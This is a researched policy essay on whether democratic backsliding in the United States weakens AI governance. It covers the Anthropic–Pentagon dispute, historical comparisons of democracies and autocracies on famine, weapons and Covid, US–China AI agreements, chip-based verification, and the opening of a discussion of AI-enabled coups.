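The rulings are also easier to dismiss as partisan because of who appointed the judges. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, although Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Democratic presidents appointed most of its judges, so a reversal might look just as partisan to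 Republicans.

Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology when they announced these measures, and neither was needed to protect military systems. The evidence is more mixed for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. The Pentagon might have excluded Anthropic even if the company had rejected its terms without speaking publicly, but it might then have used ordinary procurement rather than calling the company a security risk.

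### Does punishment deter other companies?

There is good evidence that the measures frightened companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about them, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations arguing for Anthropic told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The associations had reason to stress the harm, but the government did not dispute that the measures would discourage an ordinary company from speaking out.

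There is less evidence that any company has dropped a limit because of what happened to Anthropic. The xAI agreement came before the ban, so the ban can't explain it, and OpenAI strengthened its wording afterwards. Anthropic has kept both limits, but it had many customers outside government. A smaller company that depends on defence contracts could hardly risk the same fight. A company might also decide never to propose a limit, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

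The September ruling probably increased the risk for companies that set limits, because the Pentagon no longer has to show bad intent. Michael said on television in November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker, he said this was because Anthropic's terms ban battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much wider than the two limits Lin described. If the Pentagon treats any limit as grounds for exclusion, companies can't protect themselves by setting fewer or narrower limits.

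### Would another administration have done this?

A quarrel over military AI could have happened under any president. In 2018, during Trump's first term, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon turned to other companies and did not try to cut Google off from government work. Unlike Google, which was leaving a single project, Anthropic wanted to stay and keep its conditions. That gave the Pentagon more to argue about in 2026, although Amodei had also offered to leave.

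Trump's second administration also worked under Anthropic's limits for about a year, and signed the $200 million agreement while they were in force. That changed when Hegseth demanded the same terms from every AI supplier. A Democratic administration might have been less likely to make that demand, since Biden's own rules for national security agencies prohibited some uses of AI, but it might still have refused to let a supplier write its own exceptions.

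The public punishment is harder to imagine under most earlier administrations. The Pentagon had normally reserved the supply-chain label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and presidents don't usually ban an American company from all federal work in a social media post about its politics. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a later president of either party could exclude an American AI company from military contracts without having to show that the company meant harm.

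## Do democracies govern dangerous technologies better than autocracies?

The main reason to expect democracies to govern dangerous technologies better is that they can find and correct their mistakes more easily. Reporters can publish what a government would rather hide, voters can remove leaders who ignore a danger, and judges can order officials to stop. Democracies may still make as many mistakes as autocracies, and their leaders may be no wiser, but a dangerous policy should last longer where nobody can safely criticise it.

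### Sen's argument about famine

In the best-known version of the argument, the economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61. The government kept the policies that caused it in place for three years, and there was no opposition party or free newspaper to attack them. India's economy was in many ways weaker than China's, but its last famine was in 1943, under British rule.

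Sen's explanation depends on information and incentives. The victims of a famine are the poorest people, who can't afford food, so a government can save them by paying them to do public works. This is easy enough that a government will do it if it knows people are starving and fears the next election. Botswana and Zimbabwe got through severe droughts without famine in the early 1980s.

One objection to Sen's claim is that its terms are loose enough to protect it from counterexamples. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argues that Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe counted as a democracy for Sen's purposes, because its harassed newspapers would still have reported a famine. If a famine had occurred anyway, a defender of Sen could have replied that Zimbabwe was not really democratic. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges Sen with the hunger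 of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, though researchers still disagree about how many people died there. Malawi is also a difficult case for Sen, because hunger killed at least several hundred people there in 2002 under an elected government.

Sen himself pointed out a more important limit, which is that Indian voters and newspapers reacted to sudden starvation but tolerated chronic malnutrition. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so.

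Famine is a favourable case for democracy because it develops over months, anyone can see it, and governments know how to stop it. By contrast, a flaw in a weapon may stay hidden from all but a few dozen people with security clearances until it kills someone.

### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1943, and President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. Pressure to do so had grown since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. The army at first denied responsibility. Journalists pursued the story, Congressman Richard McCarthy held hearings, and the defence secretary asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued to the White House that biological weapons would mainly help countries too poor to build nuclear ones. The United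 States destroyed its stocks and in 1972 signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the same treaty and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The government kept to this story until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson had once found the Soviet explanation plausible. That year he led a team to the city, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

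These histories support the part of the argument about free reporting more than the parts about elections and courts. Biological weapons were not the deciding issue in any American election, and Nixon ended the programme by executive decision. He also gave up little, because the United States had nuclear weapons and many officers doubted that biological weapons were useful.

American secrecy also had victims and cover-ups. In 1950 the navy sprayed bacteria it believed harmless over San Francisco to see how an attack would spread, and the public did not learn of this until 1976. The CIA kept a small stock of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction, which a Senate committee exposed about five years later, in 1975. The Soviet deception about Sverdlovsk lasted 13 years, until after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

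### Nuclear accidents

The reactors at Chernobyl had a design flaw that could make the emergency shutdown briefly increase their power. Soviet specialists had seen this happen at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but they did not fix the flaw, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. On 26 April 1986 they pressed the shutdown button during a badly run test, and the reactor exploded. The government began evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat about 36 hours later, and announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. It later modified its other reactors of the same type, so even a secretive state could correct an error once the world knew about it.

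Democratic control also seems to weaken when information is secret, as with the American nuclear arsenal. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to compare two theories. One holds that good training and backup systems can make even very hazardous organisations extremely safe. The other, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly sets off another. Sagan had expected the arsenal to support the first theory, but found more evidence for the second.

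During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Minnesota fired at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Safety measures could also create new dangers. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar in Greenland, partly so that the crew could tell whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a fault. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, the accident would have looked like the start of a war.

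Sagan found that military organisations often hid such events or blamed individuals, so others did not learn from them. In one case, secrecy helped delay the correction of a known danger for over a decade. From the 1970s, engineers at a government weapons laboratory warned privately that a fire aboard a bomber might set off one type of nuclear missile, but the air force kept the missile on alert. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported the problem and the heads of the weapons laboratories discussed it before the Senate. Within weeks the defence secretary took the missile off the alert bombers.

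The nuclear safety records of the United States and the Soviet Union are hard to compare. The deaths at Chernobyl can't be set against the American arsenal's record of no accidental nuclear explosions, because a reactor is not comparable with a stock of weapons. Researchers also know much less about near-accidents in the Soviet arsenal, so counting known incidents would make the United States look worse partly because it opened more of its records.

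### What Covid showed

Covid allowed researchers to compare almost every country facing the same danger. Autocracies did better in early figures. One research team estimated on Transforming Society, an academic publisher's website, that democracies had 71% more deaths per head than autocracies in the first 100 days.

Official death counts, however, depend on a government's willingness and ability to count. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, compared these counts with estimates of excess deaths and treated the difference as a measure of underreporting. The last row of the table adds their two averages.

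| Deaths per 100,000 people, to September 2021 | 91 more democratic countries | 81 more autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 116 | 39 |
| Not reported | 51 | 152 |
| Total | 167 | 191 |

In official figures, autocracies had about a third as many deaths as democracies, but that advantage disappears in the totals. After adjusting for income, population and age, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear relationship between democracy and excess deaths. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, mattered more. They measured it mainly by how impartially officials followed the rules. The best administrations were associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than the worst.

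They then tested whether the effect of democracy depended on state capacity, using a model of this form:

excess deaths = a + b₁D + b₂S + b₃(D × S) + other factors

Knutsen and Kolvani's results imply that democracy's effect on deaths becomes more favourable as state capacity rises. In the weakest states, more democracy went with more deaths. Where state capacity was above about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the level of Mexico or Poland, more democracy went with fewer deaths.

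This supports a qualified version of Sen's argument, in which elections give leaders a reason to act but leaders also need a capable state to do so. China had the opposite problem. It had built an advanced system for reporting infections after the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, but officials silenced doctors who tried to raise the alarm about Covid.

Some of this association could come from the way excess deaths were estimated. Many countries lack reliable death records, and the model that estimated their excess deaths used democracy scores among its 121 inputs. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler measure of excess deaths for 80 countries in 2020 and found that more democratic countries had fewer. But only ten of the 80 countries were authoritarian, and the paper's democracy index includes how well the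 government functions, which makes it hard to separate democracy from state capacity.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found that trust predicted infections better than the type of government did. The study estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted them for conditions such as altitude and income, and compared the results with 28 indicators one at a time. Neither electoral democracy nor official scores for pandemic preparedness had a significant association with infections or with the share of infected people who died.

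Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If this link was causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented 12.9% of infections (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Bollyky and colleagues stress that their design can't show causes. Trust may itself result from good government, since people trusted each other less in countries with more corruption and inequality. People in autocracies may also be afraid to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

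The two studies are compatible, because Bollyky and colleagues tested each indicator separately and so would not have found a benefit of democracy that appears only in capable states. A reanalysis published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, used better data on underreporting and found a larger role for state capacity, though trust still mattered. Trust can also fail in a capable democracy, as the vaccination gap between American Democrats and Republicans suggests.

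China's pandemic record is hard to reconcile with the view that democracies govern better. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that China had 1 infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, compared with 433 worldwide. The government kept its lockdowns until December 2022, then dropped them abruptly after protests, while many old people were still insufficiently vaccinated. Outside estimates of the deaths over the next two months range from about one million to two million. Even the higher figure is about 140 per 100,000 people, less than half the American death rate for the whole pandemic. China's government made a serious mistake at the end, but its earlier controls had probably saved many lives, though they severely restricted personal freedom.

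### China's AI rules

China has also regulated AI quickly. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the final version took effect that August. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. China's rules require companies to use lawful training data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a service to the public. This shows that an autocracy can impose duties on powerful companies while a democratic legislature is still debating such duties.

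Most of these duties do not apply to the state's own use of AI. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an army or police force can use its own system without following them. China's 2021 law on personal data does cover government bodies, but it lets them collect data without telling people if notice would interfere with their work. The law relies largely on other officials to correct violations.

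Chinese courts have enforced privacy rights against businesses. Guo Bing, a law professor, successfully sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to use facial recognition. A similar case against the police would be much less likely to succeed, because the courts are under the Communist Party's leadership. Human Rights Watch reported that police in the Xinjiang region used a system that combined camera, phone and identity records to pick out people for investigation. The government says its measures there were needed to prevent terrorism. No independent Chinese court or newspaper could examine that claim.

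Democratic governments also exempt themselves from some AI rules. The European AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and most American AI laws regulate companies rather than the government. But the European law does limit when police may use live facial recognition in public places. And in the dispute over Anthropic's contract, an American judge blocked the government's ban on the company while the ban was in force.

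China's approach may therefore work well against some dangers, such as a company releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen. It offers little protection if the government itself misuses AI. The same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which limits what a chatbot can tell users about the government's mistakes.

### When a democracy is getting worse

All these comparisons concern how democratic a country is at a given time, whereas backsliding is a change in that level. A country that is losing its checks on power may govern dangerous technologies worse than a stable democracy or a stable autocracy, because it can lose open criticism without gaining an autocracy's ability to act. The Chinese Communist Party spent decades building the organisation that enforced its lockdowns. An elected leader who dismisses inspectors doesn't gain a similar organisation, though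 fewer objections may let him act faster.

A leader who undermines democracy may also weaken the state he controls. V-Dem distinguishes administrative capacity, which includes hiring on merit and applying rules impartially, from coercive capacity, which includes deploying military force. A backsliding government could strengthen its coercive capacity while damaging its administrative capacity. *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* argues that Erdoğan and Orbán each took control of their own party before politicising the civil service, so the party could no longer restrain them.

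Hanna Bäck and Axel Hadenius's *Democracy and State Capacity* (2008) found that administrative capacity was lowest in partly democratic countries, higher in strongly authoritarian ones, and highest in strong democracies. However, many of the partly democratic countries were becoming more democratic, so this does not show what happens when countries become less democratic.

The most direct test concerns health. In *Autocratisation and universal health coverage* (2020), Wigley, Dieleman and colleagues studied 17 countries that started becoming less democratic between 2000 and 2010. They used synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without the decline in democracy. For each country, they combined several others from a pool of 119 where democracy had not declined, weighting them to match the country's earlier record. They then compared the country with this combination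 after its decline began. Life expectancy, access to effective health services and patients' out-of-pocket spending were all worse than expected.

Tanzania shows how this can happen in an emergency. President John Magufuli, elected in 2015, restricted the opposition and the press, and in May 2020 he declared the country free of Covid. Knutsen and Kolvani report that estimated excess deaths by September 2021 were more than 1,000 times the official Covid toll. Magufuli died in March 2021, and his successor began a vaccination campaign. Tanzania is poor and would have struggled to count deaths anyway, but poverty doesn't explain why its president denied that Covid was present.

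Many governments also broke democratic standards during the pandemic, for example by jailing journalists or using violence to enforce quarantines. Edgell and colleagues (2021), cited by Knutsen and Kolvani, found no reduction in death rates where this happened. This is some evidence that giving up democratic limits in an emergency does not by itself make a government more effective.

The health study is weak support for a claim about AI. All 17 countries in it had low or middle incomes, and running clinics is very different from controlling a dangerous new technology. An economic crisis could also have caused both the political decline and the worse health. The evidence suggests that backsliding harms a government's performance, but no comparable study seems to exist for laboratories, reactors or AI.

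The United States also differs from these countries in ways that could reduce the harm. It is rich, its press still exposes official failures, and most of its experts on frontier AI work for companies, where a president can't dismiss them. But having those experts in companies could also increase the harm, because if the government loses its own testers, it must rely more on the companies to report what their models can do.

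## Does backsliding weaken AI agreements and the case for democracies leading?

A United States with weak checks on its president might govern AI badly and still be a safer country than China to build transformative AI first. Many people who want both strict AI rules and an American lead hold roughly this view, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Backsliding and polarisation also matter for an agreement between rivals, the main alternative to a race, because other governments have to judge how long an American promise will last.

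### Amodei's argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argues that democracies should reach very powerful AI before autocracies do. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs:

1. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Powerful AI would remove that limit, so the repression it made possible could be very hard to overthrow.
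2. A country far ahead in AI could also dominate other countries, which could defend themselves only with AI of similar strength.
3. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a lead may keep growing.
4. Democracies can't solve the problem by stopping, because nobody could make authoritarian governments stop as well.
5. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government already uses AI to watch its own people.
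6. Democracies should therefore stay ahead, arm themselves with AI, and refuse to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them.

Anthropic's *2028 ai leadership* reaches the same conclusion, which is the company's position. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check the premises, though it doesn't make them false.

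The conclusion also depends on democracies using such power better than autocracies would, which Amodei doesn't take for granted. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry and democracies with advanced AI as his second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. Democracies have rules that stop armies and spy agencies from turning on citizens. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those rules, and he notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and suggests that branches other than the executive might help oversee the most powerful military systems.

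Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to outsiders. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States. One of these safeguards would end the bulk purchases of personal data that American law still allows, so the United States, which is expected to lead the coalition, would not yet fully meet the conditions for joining.

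### When the leading democracy is backsliding

If checks on the American president have failed by the time transformative AI arrives, an American lead would give the power of that AI to a president nobody can stop. People who accept all six premises might then see little reason to prefer an American lead.

How much this matters depends on what the lead costs. Let Δ be the amount by which racing raises America's chance of being first. Let q be the chance that the winner uses AI for lasting repression, with one value for China and another for the United States. Racing then reduces the overall chance of lasting repression by

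Δ × (q for China − q for the United States)

As an invented example, suppose racing raises America's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and q is 60% for China and 5% for a healthy American democracy. Racing then reduces the risk of lasting repression by 0.3 × 0.55, or 16.5 percentage points. If backsliding raises the American figure to 30%, the reduction is only 9 points. Racing also leaves less time for testing, which makes a catastrophic accident more likely. Someone who thinks an accident and lasting repression are equally bad should accept up to 16.5 points of extra accident risk in the first case, but only 9 in the second. Backsliding can therefore weaken the argument for racing long before the United States becomes as repressive as China.

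Defenders of an American lead have three replies. One is that democratic institutions recover. American voters took control of Congress from the president's party in November 2026, and many countries have reversed worse declines. But the average turnaround in V-Dem's data came about five years after the decline began, and in June 2026 Amodei thought extremely powerful AI was likely if current trends held for another year or two. A recovery after the decisive period would be too late, so this reply is weakest for people who expect AI to advance quickly.

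Defenders also point out that differences of degree matter. Freedom House gives the United States 81 points out of 100 and China fewer than 10. American newspapers criticise the president daily, and his opponents win elections. This is a strong reply to the claim that the two governments are equally dangerous, but the calculation above already allows for a large difference between them.

The third reply is that power inside the United States is still dispersed. Several competing companies build frontier AI, states pass their own laws, and a federal judge blocked the president's ban on Anthropic. No Chinese company could expect a court to protect it from the party leadership. Power in the United States may not stay dispersed, though, because a US government could bring frontier development into a single national project.

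Together these replies support the claim that an American lead would be better than a Chinese one, but they don't show that securing it would justify every sacrifice.

Other critics question whether a lead would bring what Amodei expects. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, the United States might not be able to control it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another and set off an arms race. A Chinese official who read that democracies planned to "contain" autocracies with superior AI would have good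 reason to speed up China's own AI development.

Washington is building an AI coalition without requiring its members to be democracies. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners include Britain, Japan and India, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies. The State Department had said its wider supply-chain initiative was meant to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position as leverage. That aim is reasonable, but it gives members no reason to limit their use of AI against their own citizens.

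By September, Amodei (2026) was also calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The last of his three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is for democracies to attempt coordination with authoritarian governments, though he insists that China must not overtake the United States. In January he had described himself as sceptical of most international cooperation on AI.

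### Why governments believe each other's promises

A government may keep a promise because it fears retaliation or wants others to trust it later. Domestic institutions can also hold it to its word. A legislature that has approved a treaty may resist a president who wants to leave it, and reporters may expose cheating. Democracies have some advantage in keeping commitments. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that the arrival of a new leader who relied on different supporters made autocracies, but not democracies, more likely to break alliances.

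Polarisation can erode this advantage. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that it makes bipartisan support for agreements harder to win and policy swings larger when power changes hands. Rachel Myrick argues in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) that democracies in general lose much of their reputation for stability and reliability when their parties become extremely polarised.

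The earlier model of executive orders also applies to agreements that a president makes alone. With c again the chance that power changes hands at an election, and r the chance that the new president then withdraws, an agreement lasts on average

4 / (c × r) years

With c at 50%, an agreement lasts 40 years if r is 20%, but only 10 if r is 80%. A partner that must give up something valuable at the start will concede much less for the 10-year agreement.

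### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's experience shows the danger for such a partner. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty, which would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. Every Republican senator opposed the deal. Before the negotiations had finished, 47 of them told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it.

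Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was concluded. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and Biden's negotiators said they couldn't give one.

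Trump's personal views mattered, but his party's opposition came first, so another Republican president might also have withdrawn. Senate approval would have helped, but it doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and the treaty lasted 30 years before George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

### Can a president with few checks make better deals?

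A president whom Congress rarely resists can make offers that other presidents could not, which is valuable if the danger from AI is urgent. Trump's administration has licensed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite bipartisan opposition, and his party is unlikely to call him weak for talking to Xi Jinping.

But a president can act alone to reverse anything he did alone, and so can his successor. Backsliding may add another problem, because foreign governments learn much about American behaviour from congressional hearings, court cases and the press. If those sources provide less information, partners have to rely more on the president's word.

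However, polarisation endangers some agreements more than others. Democrats have mostly asked for more AI safety measures, so a Democrat elected in 2028 would have little reason to abandon a safety agreement that Trump had signed. A Republican might be more willing to abandon one signed by a Democrat. There is a small precedent for continuity. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2026 Trump reached a broader understanding of the same kind. An AI agreement also might not need to last long. If the most dangerous period falls within a few years, two governments that keep their promises until January 2029 could achieve a great deal.

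### The US–China AI dialogue

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not explain when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose.

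American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but no regular series followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described more ambitious plans for the new dialogue. He expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In mid-November, though, the incident channel was not yet operating, and communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to a VOA report citing Reuters. By early December, there was no news that the channel had opened.

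Domestic polarisation and weakened oversight could limit a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, even if both presidents sincerely want it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. California has a reporting requirement, but Congress has not passed a national one. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety bodies could run the channel, but the Commerce Department's testing centre has lost staff and has no permanent head.

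On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in AI's military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". No written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control and prevent security risks, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nobody has publicly defined a "major" action. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had refused to accept a similar principle in a contract with Anthropic, although it said it had no interest in weapons without human involvement.

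According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump also announced "joint guardrails", said both leaders wanted moderate regulation, and added that "whoever wins SI wins." Rivals can warn each other about accidents while competing, but a guardrail that would slow the leading country down conflicts with the aim of winning. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

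Such modest promises suit a relationship with little trust. A government that reports an incident gets immediate help in avoiding a crisis, and loses little if the other side withdraws a year later. A joint slowdown would require much more trust from both sides, because if one country slowed down and the other broke the agreement, the first might never recover its position.

### Britain's plan for the G20

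Britain hopes to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies including the United States and China. He wants "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups drew up principles that each country then applied, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports.

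Burnham has since given a little more detail. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, a repost of a Reuters report, lists his principles as human control, transparency, independent verification and wide benefits. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee them. He hopes to secure the compact at a leaders' summit in November 2027, but accepts that the world can't wait until then to act.

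The United States has already persuaded the G20 to support lighter regulation of AI. In September 2026 ministers from every member endorsed the non-binding "Carolina Principles", which discourage new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The administration argues that lighter rules will bring more growth and innovation. Leaders are due to adopt the principles at their December summit in Florida, where Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, suggests that Burnham will avoid any substantial move there and begin private talks instead. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

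American participation has been unpredictable even within one presidency. The United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, which covered AI, partly because of concerns about the host country, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* explains. A year later it was hosting the G20 and proposing its own rules. Polarisation between the parties can't explain that change, because the same president made both decisions.

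Another weakness in the comparison with 2008 is that a compact on frontier AI would reach a Congress that has not agreed on a basic federal standard. After the financial crisis, G20 governments could apply financial principles through existing regulators and laws, and Congress passed a major banking law in 2010. Britain could still, for example, get companies to accept common tests without new American law. A G20 agreement would also include developing countries, which the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* describes as highly exposed to AI-related risks and largely absent from plans for a democratic coalition.

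### What verification could replace

Governments that distrust each other can still cooperate if each can check what the other does. For AI, chips are the easiest thing to check, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would compare it with snapshots from a random sample of chips.

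The sample need not be large. If a fraction f of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of chips are used to cheat, 300 checks have a 95% chance of detecting it. This assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips and that the snapshots are genuine. A secret data centre would defeat the method, and better algorithms could let a cheat train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

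Some promises are much harder to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other within minutes. Inspectors could do little to check the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

Verification also can't stop a government from leaving an agreement openly. Inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance when Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal. Two governments can reduce that danger by taking small steps in turn, so that neither loses much if the other leaves. For instance, they might pause the largest training runs for three months and renew the pause only if inspections went well. A short, renewable commitment would suit a polarised democracy better than a promise meant to last for decades.

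The technology for such inspections is not ready. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that the United States develop it faster, partly to make agreements between distrustful parties possible. Amodei's January essay cited the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism as a reason to doubt that autocracies would ever stop. Toda Peace Institute argues instead that if verification is difficult, governments should start work on it early. Even a government that expected no agreement for years would benefit from the work, because it could not design and test an inspection system in the middle of a crisis.

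## Could a leader use AI to turn backsliding into lasting control?

Elected leaders who weaken courts and legislatures can usually still be removed, because they need soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to help them. Advanced AI could reduce that need. Dario Amodei's argument for an American lead in AI starts from the fear that autocrats could use it this way, but an elected leader who had already removed most legal checks could do the same.

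Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024) distinguish backsliding, which voters can still halt at an election, from "dictatorial drift", which ends with a leader whose power no legal procedure can undo. Even such leaders can fall to a coup, an uprising or a general strike, so their control would be lasting only if those failed too.

### Why rulers need other people

A president who wants to jail a rival needs a prosecutor to bring the case, police to make the arrest and guards to hold the prisoner. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding his White House tapes. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. But the refusals had turned the order into a national scandal, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

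Soldiers can refuse too. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded South Korea's special forces during the martial law of December 2024, later testified that President Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon denied giving the order. In June 2020 Donald Trump threatened to use the army against riots that he said governors were failing to stop. His defence secretary, Mark Esper, publicly opposed doing so, and Trump did not carry out the threat.

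Refusal to help a leader is an unreliable check, since most governments that set out to control the courts have found enough willing lawyers. But needing help still constrains a leader. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson points out that leaders centralising power need a justification their supporters can rally behind, which makes it hard to grab power brazenly. Supporters can also turn on a leader. Milan Svolik calculated in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to coups.

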